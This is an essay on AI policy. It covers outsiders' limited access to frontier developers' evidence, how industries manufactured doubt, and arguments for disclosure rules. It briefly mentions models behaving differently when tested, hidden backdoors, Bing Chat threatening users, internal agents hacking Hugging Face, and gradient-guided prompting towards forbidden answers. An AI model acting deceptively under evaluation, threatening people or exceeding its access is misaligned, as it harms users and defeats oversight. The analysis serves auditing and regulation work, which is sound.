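# Who Holds the Evidence on AI Risk, and Whether Demands for Proof Manufacture Doubt

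## What developers hold and what outsiders can see

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments considering regulation want to know what these models can do and what harm they have caused, but the companies hold most of the relevant records. A regulator that needs evidence before it can act must therefore get most of it from the firms it would regulate.

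Safety-relevant information is anything that would change a careful judgement of a model's risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) lists more than thirty sources that an outside auditor might want, from a model's output probabilities to board minutes and casual conversations with employees. Most arguments about proof concern only a few of these sources.

### The inventory

A model is in practice a file of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but developers keep the weights of other models private and only let the public send queries. The public version is trained to refuse harmful requests, and separate filters screen its inputs and outputs. Developers can turn the filters off, and can run "helpful-only" versions that never had the refusal training. A few outside testers have used these versions. Everyone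 else has to guess what the model could do for someone who stole the weights or got past the filters, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered.

Developers test their models before release and summarise the results in a system card, the report they publish with a model. They keep most of the rest private, including full transcripts and how hard the testers tried to draw out dangerous skills. Outside evaluators may get little more than the public does. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) mentions that OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, an attestation confirming only that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. A poor score on a weapons-related task may mean that the model lacks the skill or that the testers prompted it badly,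 and a reader needs the transcripts to tell which. A reader who has only the card also cannot check for selective disclosure, in which a developer publishes favourable findings and withholds unfavourable ones.

Training data and methods are even harder to see. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators rarely, if ever, receive the data or even basic documentation of the training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from over thirty countries and international bodies, cites research in which filtering dangerous biology out of the training text kept models from acquiring knowledge about biological threats. A developer's claim to have done such filtering therefore matters a good deal if true, but outsiders cannot check how much dangerous text slipped through. They also cannot check whether the questions of a public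 test were in the training text, in which case a high score may reflect memory more than skill.

Once a model is in use, the developer's logs are the fullest record of what people do with it. Outsiders see the misuse reports that companies choose to publish, along with press stories and user complaints. These sources don't show how often a model contributes to harm, and tests before release are a poor substitute for usage records. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on standard benchmarks as the more reliable models. For such reasons, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, favours adverse event reporting, a system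 for collecting reports of harm after release.

Developers also run models that they have not released, some more capable than anything on sale. Assessors typically cannot see these models. A regulator who looks only at products cannot tell how capable the strongest existing model is, or what its owner lets it do. Unreleased models can also cause harm. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* recounts how internal OpenAI agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

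### Levels of access

How much an outsider can learn about a model depends on how much access the developer gives. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) takes the terms black-, grey- and white-box from software testing and adds two of its own. "Outside-the-box" access covers documents and other context, while "de facto white-box" access lets an outsider run any test on a model without being able to copy its weights.

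| Level | What the evaluator gets | A test it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Questions in, answers out, through a chat window or a programming interface (API) | Put a fixed set of virology questions to the model and count the right answers |
| Grey-box | Some internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word | Measure how likely a harmful answer is, even if the model almost never writes it |
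| White-box | The full system: weights, internal signals, freedom to retrain | Train the model briefly on harmful examples and see whether a dormant skill appears |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documentation, internal test results | Search the training data for the test's own questions |

The grey-box test works as follows. A language model writes an answer $t_1, \dots, t_n$ to a prompt $q$ one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives each candidate token a probability. The probability of the whole answer is the product

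$$P(t_1,\dots,t_n \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid q, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

If a particular harmful answer has a probability of one in 100,000, a black-box tester would need to ask about 100,000 times, on average, to see it once. A tester with the token probabilities can compute that probability directly. White-box access adds gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. A tester can use them to calculate which change of wording pushes the model towards a forbidden answer, make the change and repeat, instead of searching by trial and error as a black-box tester must.

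Casper and colleagues argued that black-box audits miss failures outside the usual test sets, such as backdoors (hidden triggers that switch a model's behaviour). They also argued that these audits can mislead, because a developer who knows the tests can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. They were responding to a view with some support in the industry. When lobbying the European Union in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system than direct access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. *Black-Box Access* calls this claim unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a milder case for black-box access, arguing that it is the least an informative audit needs, yields evidence about the actual system, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The two papers disagree less than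 their titles suggest, because black-box access could be the minimum for an informative audit and still not be enough.

Researchers also use the names of the access levels differently. Casper and colleagues put retraining a model on custom data under white-box access, Charnock and colleagues put it under grey-box, and Brundage and colleagues list it as outside-the-box. Readers therefore learn little from an audit that reports "grey-box access" unless it also lists what the auditors could do.

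Short deadlines also limit outside evaluators, who can find obvious weaknesses in a few weeks or less but usually cannot build new tests or rerun failed ones. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, according to Charnock and colleagues, but the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

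At the start of 2026, most evaluators had the same access as any customer. The deepest pilots that Brundage and colleagues knew of were limited to API testing, some non-public documents, the model's written-out reasoning, helpful-only versions of the model, private assurances from the company and one staff interview.

Anthropic went much further in October, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes this access as company laptops, office space, and roughly the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk assessors have. METR may publish without Anthropic's consent. Anthropic can ask for removals only in narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR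 may then say publicly what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, still need the company's permission to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes them but says they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. All these arrangements are voluntary, and a regulator learns from them only what the evaluators publish.

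Outsiders' access to a developer's employees seems easier to lose than access to its files. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it described as violations of its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report that appears in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes their account, and no public evidence shows who is right.

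### The reasons for secrecy

Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything because some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power or training, is commercially sensitive. Other reasons appear in the terms of access and in the research on audits, and they differ in how much withholding they can justify.

Developers have real trade secrets to protect. An outsider can work out features of a model's architecture from the probabilities it returns, and an evaluator who serves several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. These risks are a reason to keep architecture, data recipes and perhaps computing budgets secret, but it is hard to see how they justify withholding the result of a bioweapons test or the number of incidents last quarter.

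Security is the best reason for guarding the weights and the details of how the filters work, since nobody can undo the theft of a copy. But it does not rule out deep testing. Casper and colleagues describe interfaces through which an evaluator runs white-box tests while the weights stay on the developer's servers, and Charnock and colleagues add on-site reading rooms, temporary accounts and logs of who opened what. Some newer tools are still awkward to use. For example, secure enclaves, which let an outsider compute on data without seeing it, require every party to be online at once. The safeguards also take staff time, and a company may not have people who know how to run them.

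The logs contain users' conversations, so privacy is a strong reason not to hand over raw records but hardly a reason to withhold counts.

Publishing dangerous details could itself cause harm. The transcript of a biology test may name particular pathogens, and a report on the filters may show how to evade them. Redacting these details makes sense if someone independent checks the redactions. METR has done this at least once. It read the unredacted version of a safety document and could then say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable.

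Of the reasons for secrecy, legal exposure is the hardest to limit. Anthropic gave attorney-client privilege as one of its grounds for asking METR to remove material. In US law, that privilege protects communications between a company and its lawyers but not the underlying facts. But a memo that records a known danger is useful to anyone who later sues, and Bengio and colleagues note that liability for AI harms remains unclear. They also point out that silence about training data can conceal the use of copyrighted or unlicensed work. This motive for secrecy grows with the seriousness of what a record contains, so it is strongest for the documents a regulator would most want to read.

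Apart from legal exposure, these are mainly reasons not to publish. They count much less against showing the material to an inspector bound by confidentiality, as companies already do with financial auditors. Brundage and colleagues conclude that legitimate reasons do not come close to explaining all the current gaps in public reporting. Several of them have a stake in this conclusion because they work for organisations that carry out or promote such inspections. Charnock and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, but not fully independently, since the two papers share authors. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is better evidence, because Anthropic had strong commercial reasons for caution and was still able to show outsiders much of what it says it cannot publish.

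### Acting on thin evidence

Developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up and how their models scored on internal tests, but policymakers often do not. Bengio and colleagues call these gaps "information asymmetries." In most sciences a doubtful outsider can repeat the experiment, but independent researchers cannot afford to train a leading model, so they depend on what the developer shows them. Training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020, a rate that would take the largest training runs past $1 billion by 2027.

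This, along with gaps in the science itself, creates what the Safety Report calls the "evidence dilemma". Models improve within months, while evidence about their effects takes much longer to collect and assess. A government that acts early may lock in ineffective or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Evidence on AI risk can be missing for two reasons, which call for different remedies. Some of it does not exist. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will do, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently in tests. Time and research might answer such questions, but opening the companies' files would not. Other evidence is already in company records, and waiting for it achieves nothing unless somebody discloses it or the law compels disclosure. Arguments about whether to "wait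 for the evidence" often fail to distinguish the two cases.

Evidence-based AI policy, in its contentious sense, is the view that costly or hard-to-reverse rules on AI should wait for strong evidence of the risk they address. Bommasani and colleagues use the phrase more broadly. They count modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and the history of other industries as evidence, alongside harms already observed, and they recommend policies designed to generate more evidence. Two officials who both support evidence-based policy can therefore disagree about whether there is enough evidence.

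People often ask for evidence of marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. If a novice can find the same instructions for making a toxin with a web search, the model has added little. Researchers can measure this directly by giving one group of novices the model and a search engine, giving another group only the search engine, and comparing how far each gets. To test the worst case, they must give the first group a version without safeguards, which the developer controls. The result also depends on the baseline. Some companies measure added risk against models already on the market, so each new model can look harmless while the total risk grows.

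All these disputes involve two legal concepts, the burden of proof and the standard of proof. The burden of proof is the duty to supply the evidence, and the side that bears it loses if the evidence is missing. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, while most civil courts require only that a claim be more likely true than not. Legislators can set both the burden and the standard. After a medicine called elixir sulfanilamide killed over 100 people in the United States in 1937, Congress put the burden on drug makers, requiring them to show that a new drug was safe before they could sell it. If the regulator bears the burden but the company holds the records, a missing test result counts in the company's favour, whatever the reason it is missing. A higher standard then means that the regulator has to obtain even more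 results.

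## How the tobacco, lead and oil industries used doubt

Cigarette makers, the producers of leaded petrol and the oil company Exxon had their own research on the dangers of their products while governments were deciding whether to regulate them. In public, their executives and scientists stressed how much was still unknown. Historians call this manufactured doubt, meaning uncertainty that an interested party deliberately creates, inflates or prolongs to delay action.

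The best-known history is *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), in which Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway trace the same methods from tobacco to acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. The epidemiologist David Michaels found similar campaigns over asbestos, benzene and other workplace poisons in *Doubt Is Their Product* (2008). Robert Proctor, a historian who has testified against tobacco companies, coined the word "agnotology" for the study of ignorance. He distinguishes ignorance that exists because nobody has looked from ignorance that somebody produces on purpose. In practice the two overlap, because a company can exploit a real gap in knowledge as easily as an invented one.

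### Tobacco

By the early 1950s several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. *Reader's Digest* brought the link to a mass audience in December 1952 with the article "Cancer by the Carton", and the next year doctors at a New York cancer hospital reported that cigarette tar painted on mice caused malignant tumours. In December 1953 the heads of the big American tobacco companies met with the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton to plan a response. According to *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018), they decided to fight science with science.

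In January 1954, tobacco companies published *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* as an advertisement in 448 newspapers, reaching an estimated 43 million Americans. They said that lung cancer had many possible causes, that the authorities disagreed about them, and that nobody had proved smoking to be one. They also said that the statistics could equally implicate other aspects of modern life. The companies said they believed cigarettes were not harmful but offered no evidence, and most of their argument concerned what their critics had failed to prove. They also promised to support impartial research and to put people's health above every other consideration.

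The new Tobacco Industry Research Committee, under the geneticist C. C. Little, gave grants to scientists and sent a pamphlet on the "cigarette controversy" to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers. *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* (Brandt, 2012) argues that the industry built a scientific controversy by creating financial ties between itself and academics. The sugar industry had already set up a research foundation in 1943, and *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* recounts that the tobacco committee hired that foundation's first scientific director.

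Weatherall and colleagues, relying on Oreskes and Conway, report that the companies' own research had already linked smoking to health risks when the campaign began. Executives also knew that nicotine was addictive before the US Surgeon General published his 1964 report on smoking. His committee had asked the industry for relevant information, but the companies withheld what they knew about nicotine, and the report hardly mentioned it. The Surgeon General did not publish a report on nicotine addiction until 1988. Outsiders had discovered the cancer link independently, but the government could have learned more about addiction from the companies' files.

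In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in an internal memo that "doubt is our product" because it was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind.

The companies asked for more research and, when regulation came, for weak rules. The first federal warning label, in 1966, was a single line saying that smoking "may be hazardous". According to Bommasani and colleagues, the companies had lobbied for a line like this and fought a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on the packet. They also favoured voluntary codes. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* cites a 1989 planning document showing that companies knew such codes didn't work and promoted them to avoid binding rules.

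The first warning label came twelve years after the *Frank Statement*, but the campaign was not the only reason for the delay. Smoking was part of ordinary life, including for doctors and legislators, and the industry gave money to politicians. Weatherall and colleagues admit that change might have been slow anyway. A later delay is easier to measure. Landman and Glantz (2009) describe how a Philip Morris strategy called "sand in the gears" delayed the Environmental Protection Agency's risk assessment of second-hand smoke by two and a half years, until December 1992.

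Most of what historians know about the tobacco companies' private views comes from documents that whistleblowers leaked or courts forced the companies to release. The first research based on these files appeared in 1995. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general, agreeing to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years. The settlement also forced the release of more documents and, as *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* notes, closed three industry research bodies. In a separate federal case, the companies argued that they had kept the promises of the 1954 *Frank Statement* and that the government had not proved any intent to defraud. Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against them in 2006, finding that they had formed a continuing illegal "enterprise".

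### Leaded petrol

General Motors researchers discovered in 1921 that a small amount of tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, and leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923. Doctors already knew that lead was a poison. In October 1924 five workers died after making the additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, and the following May the Surgeon General called a conference on whether to allow it.

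Robert Kehoe, a physician working for the industry, told the conference that a product as useful as leaded petrol should be given up only on facts showing actual harm, not on opinions about danger. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard expert on industrial poisons, doubted that anyone could ever make it safe. A committee of experts then spent a few months examining drivers and garage workers. It found no good grounds for a ban but urged the government to keep studying the question as more cars came onto the roads.

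The government did little of that work. For the next four decades, most of the data came from Kehoe's own laboratory at the University of Cincinnati, which General Motors, DuPont and the Ethyl Corporation funded. Kehoe was also medical director of Ethyl, which sold the additive. The environmental scientist Jerome Nriagu later called Kehoe's rule the "show me the data" paradigm. Critics needed years of measurements to meet this rule, which sounds like ordinary scientific caution, and the people making most of the measurements worked for the industry.

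Kehoe held that lead occurred naturally in the human body and did no harm below a certain level in the blood. He may well have believed this, but his rule would have favoured the producers whether or not he did. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Kehoe had confused typical levels of lead with natural ones, and that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as their distant ancestors. Patterson had become an expert on traces of lead through his work on the age of the Earth, and he didn't depend on the lead industry for his data.

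The Environmental Protection Agency ordered a gradual reduction of lead in petrol in 1973, 48 years after the conference. The producers sued. In 1976 a federal appeals court upheld the rules, holding that the agency could act on a significant risk without proving actual harm. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996.

### Oil

In 1968 a report for the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main US trade association, warned that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels could melt ice caps and raise sea levels. Exxon began its own climate research in the 1970s. In 1977 one of its scientists, James Black, briefed the company's management committee on a possible "super-interglacial", a period hotter than any in at least 150,000 years.

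*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) collects every known temperature forecast that scientists at Exxon, and later ExxonMobil, reported between 1977 and 2003. The 16 forecasts came from seven internal memos and five peer-reviewed papers. Company scientists built or ran the models for 12 of them, mostly with academic partners, and took the other four from outside research.

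The researchers compared each forecast with the warming that followed, and counted a match if the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero. Ten of the 16 forecasts matched (63%). Some were high, low and central versions of the same forecast, and counting each graph or table once gives 10 matches out of 12 (83%). The "63%-83% accuracy" that Bommasani and colleagues report is the share of forecasts that matched, not the accuracy of any one forecast.

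A forecast with wide error bars passes this test more easily, so the researchers also calculated a skill score,

$$S = 1 - \frac{E_{\text{forecast}}}{E_{\text{no change}}},$$

where $E$ is the root-mean-square error, a measure of how far a forecast typically misses. A perfect forecast scores 100%, and one that does no better than assuming no warming at all scores zero. The company's own models averaged 72%. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%. On average, the forecasts that company scientists reported put warming at 0.20°C per decade, while 18 academic and government models averaged 0.19°C.

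In public, ExxonMobil presented climate science as less certain than its own scientists had found it to be. A 1988 Exxon memo proposed to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. In 2000 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand the climate well enough to make reasonable predictions or to justify "drastic measures". His successor, Rex Tillerson, called climate models "not competent" in 2013. The company's own scientists had reported error margins only slightly wider than those of academics, and narrow enough to rule out the possibility that humans were causing no warming.

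Two of the three researchers have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, and Supran and colleagues received money from the Rockefeller Family Fund. But the documents and temperature records are public, so a sceptic can repeat the comparison.

Tillerson was still questioning the main causes of climate change 36 years after Black's briefing. Nobody can say how many years these statements delayed climate policy, because governments had other reasons to put off expensive changes to their energy supply. Some of the company's science was already public, since five of the 12 documents were journal papers, and university scientists had reached much the same conclusions. Governments would have learned little about the climate from an earlier release of the memos, but they would have seen that ExxonMobil's executives were contradicting their own scientists.

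### Misleading people with honest studies

An industry can create doubt without publishing false results. Weatherall and colleagues show how with a computer model of scientists, policy makers and a "propagandist". The scientists compare two actions. Action A works half the time. Action B works slightly more often, say 55% of the time, but at first nobody knows whether it is slightly better or slightly worse than A. In the tobacco case, B could stand for giving up smoking.

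In each round, the scientists who favour B test it several times and report the results. The policy makers run no tests, but hear from some of the scientists and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The propagandist sees every study and sends the policy makers only those in which B did badly. Weatherall and colleagues call this "selective sharing".

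There are plenty of such studies to send. In a study of $n$ trials, where $n$ is even, the chance that B succeeds in fewer than half is

$$P(x < n/2) = \sum_{i=0}^{n/2-1} \binom{n}{i}\, 0.55^{\,i}\; 0.45^{\,n-i}.$$

This comes to about 26% for 10 trials and 13% for 100. Another 23% of the 10-trial studies end in a tie, so only about half correctly show B to be better.

Now take a policy maker who is deciding whether B's true success rate is 55% or 45%. A study with $x$ successes in $n$ trials multiplies her odds in favour of 55% by

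$$\left(\frac{0.55}{0.45}\right)^{2x-n}.$$

The exponent is the number of successes minus the number of failures. It averages +1 across all 10-trial studies but about −3 across the misleading ones, so one misleading study cancels roughly three average ones. Since 26% of studies mislead, the propagandist can use each scientist testing B to add an average of about −0.79 to the exponent per round. If the policy maker hears directly from a share $s$ of the scientists, and all of them are testing B, her belief moves towards the truth on average only when $s - 0.79 > 0$, so she has to follow about four-fifths of the field. If she notices when the propagandist sends her a study she has already seen, the condition becomes $s - 0.79(1-s) > 0$, and 44% of the field is enough.

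In many of the simulations, policy makers became nearly certain of the wrong answer while every scientist was more than 99% sure of the right one. Adding scientists did not necessarily help, because when policy makers listened to a fixed number of them, a larger field often just gave the propagandist more misleading studies to pass on.

A company can also fund its own studies and publish only the favorable ones, which the paper calls "biased production". Suppose it can pay for 1,000 trials of B. An honest report would show about 550 successes and 450 failures. But if the company divides the trials into small studies and leaves out the unfavorable ones, its published results can show more failures than successes.

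| Trials per study | Number of studies | Chance that a study misleads | Expected misleading studies | Excess of failures over successes in them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 45% | 450 | 450 |
| 10 | 100 | 26% | 26 | 79 |
| 100 | 10 | 13% | 1.3 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.07% | almost none | almost none |

Every published study would be genuine, so a reviewer who checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong. Only someone who knew how many studies the company had run could see the bias. Even so, Weatherall and colleagues found that selectively sharing outside scientists' work often worked better than biased production, because the outside scientists pay for the research and readers have less reason to distrust it.

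Journalists can have a similar effect without meaning to. From 1949 to 1987, a US rule called the Fairness Doctrine required broadcasters to balance their coverage of controversial subjects. Oreskes and Conway argue that the tobacco industry used it to get its side on air. Weatherall and colleagues modelled a journalist who reports one study for each side in every round. Policy makers in the model still moved towards the truth, but much more slowly than when the journalist reported everything.

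Funders can also choose which honest methods to support. The paper draws on work by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner, who discuss drugs intended to prevent deaths from heart disease. Industry funded studies that measured irregular heartbeats, and these made the drugs look successful. Later studies that counted deaths showed that the drugs were killing patients. The industry-funded scientists didn't have to change their methods or hide anything, because industry had funded people who already measured heartbeats.

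The model leaves out a good deal. Its policy makers accept each result without asking who sent it or why. The model also applies best to small effects. If B succeeded 70% of the time, only about 5% of 10-trial studies would mislead. Smoking greatly raises the risk of lung cancer, so chance alone would have produced few large studies that missed the link. This suggests that the tobacco companies gained less from circulating contrary results than from disputing what counted as proof and pointing to other causes, as the *Frank Statement* did. Weatherall and colleagues accept that a model cannot show what happened, but they think that, together with the historical record, it makes a strong case that the strategy delayed regulation.

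### What the cases share

The tobacco, lead and oil histories share four features: private knowledge, public denial, a shifting standard of proof and funded distraction. Some of these features are clearer in one industry than in another.

Private knowledge mattered most in the lead case, because outsiders had little data until the 1960s. Tobacco and oil companies had a smaller advantage, since independent scientists had already found the main danger. Public denial is clearest in those two industries, where historians can use leaked and released documents to compare what executives said with what their scientists had told them.

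Tobacco companies changed the proof they demanded as the evidence on smoking grew. They answered surveys of smokers by questioning the statistics, and mouse experiments by citing scientists who doubted what the results meant. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965, a year after the Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer, that it should not act without "reasonably positive evidence". It also quotes the physicist Fred Singer, who wrote in 1990 that climate science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action". Kehoe, by contrast, asked for proof of actual harm in 1925 and was still asking for it in the 1960s.

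Research funded as a distraction can be excellent. The tobacco committee supported Wilhelm Hueper, who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. This important finding also gave the companies another cause of lung cancer to talk about. The oil industry's distractions were often weaker as science. In 2004 the Cato Institute, a think tank with funding from ExxonMobil, claimed that scientists who predicted global cooling once "had the upper hand". According to a review that Supran and colleagues cite, only about 14% of the relevant papers from 1965 to 1977 predicted cooling. Distraction is harder to find in the lead case, although Kehoe's work on natural lead drew attention away from the lead in exhaust fumes.

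Historians chose these cases knowing the products had proved dangerous. They have written much less about companies that asked for more evidence and were right, so the histories cannot show how often such requests are dishonest. Bommasani and colleagues, who use the tobacco and oil cases to argue for transparency in AI, say they are not attributing the same motives to AI companies.

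## The charge: asking for proof from those who control it is a way to delay

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the most powerful AI models write and follow safety plans. Google and other large technology companies opposed it, as did eight Democratic members of Congress from California, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). On 15 August the eight wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy" and that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, saying the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science".

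Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, similarly wrote that governments should keep to existing rules until they understood the marginal risks of AI. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, by seventeen researchers (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), also called for the evidence of a risk to meet a "high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal" policies against it.

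In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper and colleagues reply to these demands. They don't object to evidence. They object to making all regulation wait for it, because some regulation is the best way to get it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The available evidence on AI risk is biased.
2. A government that insists on strong evidence will therefore neglect some real risks.
3. Waiting leaves the bias in place.
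4. So a lack of evidence is a reason to pass rules that produce evidence, even if it is also a reason to postpone rules on what companies may build.

### How the evidence is biased

Developers choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a search assistant that sometimes threatened the people using it. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them. Users had seen the threats, but outsiders lacked the explanation they needed to judge whether a more powerful assistant might go wrong in the same way.

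Some harms are also hard to measure. Developers can easily train a model not to insult a demographic group, and testers can easily check that it doesn't. But the model may still describe members of that group in subtly different terms, which is much harder to test. Standard tests may not measure what their names suggest. Ren and colleagues, cited by Casper and colleagues, found that many harmlessness benchmarks mostly reflected a model's general capability.

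Unprecedented harms leave no record until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the 1986 launch that destroyed it, and Casper and colleagues say that this record helped lull engineers into neglecting warnings. Nine successes are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because even if every launch had carried a 5% chance of disaster, there would have been a 63% chance of nine successes in a row.

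The people who study AI are another source of bias. Most come from a few countries, and they may miss harms that matter elsewhere, such as caste prejudice in India. Birhane and colleagues examined the values in 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019 and found that performance dominated, far ahead of users' rights or ethical principles. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025), a magazine article that restates much of the case, reports that only 2% of the papers mentioned any possible harm from the technology.

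Many researchers also work for the companies. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Large technology companies also fund many academics. In a blog version of their paper, Casper and colleagues add that companies sometimes practise "safety washing", presenting research as safety work when it does little specifically for safety.

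Only some of these biases come from the companies' control of the evidence. If Microsoft had opened its files, outsiders could have learned why Bing Chat misbehaved, but no company's files contain a reliable measure of subtle prejudice or the record of a disaster that hasn't happened yet. Those gaps support the broader point that governments sometimes have to act on predictions. Casper and colleagues quote Oreskes and Conway on early research into global warming and the ozone hole, in which scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and their predictions prompted people to look for it.

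### What a lack of evidence shows

Seeing no evidence of danger should reassure a regulator only if such evidence would probably have come out if the danger were real. Casper and colleagues don't estimate that probability, but invented numbers show how much it matters.

Suppose a regulator thinks that a new model has a 20% chance of being hazardous. Call this starting probability $p$. Let $d$ be the chance that a real hazard would become public before the regulator has to decide, and assume that a harmless model never produces evidence of a hazard. If nothing has come out, Bayes' rule gives

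$$P(\text{hazardous} \mid \text{no evidence}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}.$$

Suppose a regulator sees no evidence of a hazard. If a hazard would become public only 30% of the time, the chance that it exists falls from 20% to $0.14/0.94$, or about 15%. If outsiders would find it 90% of the time, the chance falls to $0.02/0.82$, or about 2%.

It may help to imagine 100 such models, of which 20 are hazardous and 80 are harmless.

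| Chance that a hazard becomes public | Hazardous models exposed | Hazardous models still hidden | Chance that a model with no evidence against it is hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 20 | 20% |
| 30% | 6 | 14 | 15% |
| 60% | 12 | 8 | 9% |
| 90% | 18 | 2 | 2% |

In the row for 30%, a regulator who restricts only the models with public evidence against them will miss 14 of the 20 hazardous ones. A regulator who restricts every model will catch those 14, but will also restrict 80 harmless models. Both policies are bad, and the regulator can't improve on them much by thinking harder about the existing evidence. A rule that raised the chance of exposure to 90% would leave only two hazardous models hidden, without restricting any harmless ones. This is the strongest argument for the kind of regulation that Casper and colleagues want.

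Whether the regulator should act can also depend on how likely a real hazard was to be exposed. Suppose that restricting a model does a tenth as much harm as the hazard would, and that the restriction would prevent the hazard entirely. The regulator should restrict any model with more than a 10% chance of being hazardous. If the regulator initially puts that chance at 20%, a lack of evidence lowers it below 10% only if a real hazard would have been exposed more than about 56% of the time.

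Hiscott cites the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Strictly speaking, this is wrong, because if a hazard had any chance of becoming public, finding no evidence of it is a reason to worry a little less. But it can be a very weak reason, and it is weakest when the company that the evidence would hurt decides whether to release it.

Waiting helps in some cases. If a hazard had a new 30% chance of being exposed each year, five years without evidence would lower the regulator's 20% to about 4%. But suppose that 30% of hazards show up in ordinary use during the first year, while evidence of the rest stays in company records that nobody can demand. After five years without evidence, the chance is still 15%. Casper and colleagues' claim that waiting leaves the bias in place is true in this second case, but less true of harms that users can see for themselves, as they did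 with Bing Chat.

The result depends on the regulator's starting estimate, which the calculation doesn't supply. If the regulator had begun at 1%, a lack of evidence would have left the chance of a hazard at 0.7%, even if a real hazard had only a 30% chance of being exposed. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers who doubt that anyone can meaningfully estimate the risk from human-level AI, could reasonably ask where the 20% came from. The critics need some independent reason to think a hazard plausible before they can give the company's silence much weight.

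### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules on AI. For process rules they think "the exact opposite applies", because the rules would supply some of the missing understanding.

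They list 15 objectives. Governments could set up institutes to study AI risk and require developers to register their frontier models, including those they don't plan to release. Developers might have to assess risks themselves, commission an independent assessment, monitor models in use and report serious incidents. The public would see redacted versions of most of the resulting documents, and regulators would see the full versions. Other objectives cover whistleblowers, security, shutdown procedures and labels on AI-generated content.

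By the paper's count, the European Union had enacted nine of the 15 in full and five in part as of February 2025. The United States, Britain and Canada each had only one in force, a government institute. None of the seven jurisdictions in the comparison let courts compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors, which is also one of the 15.

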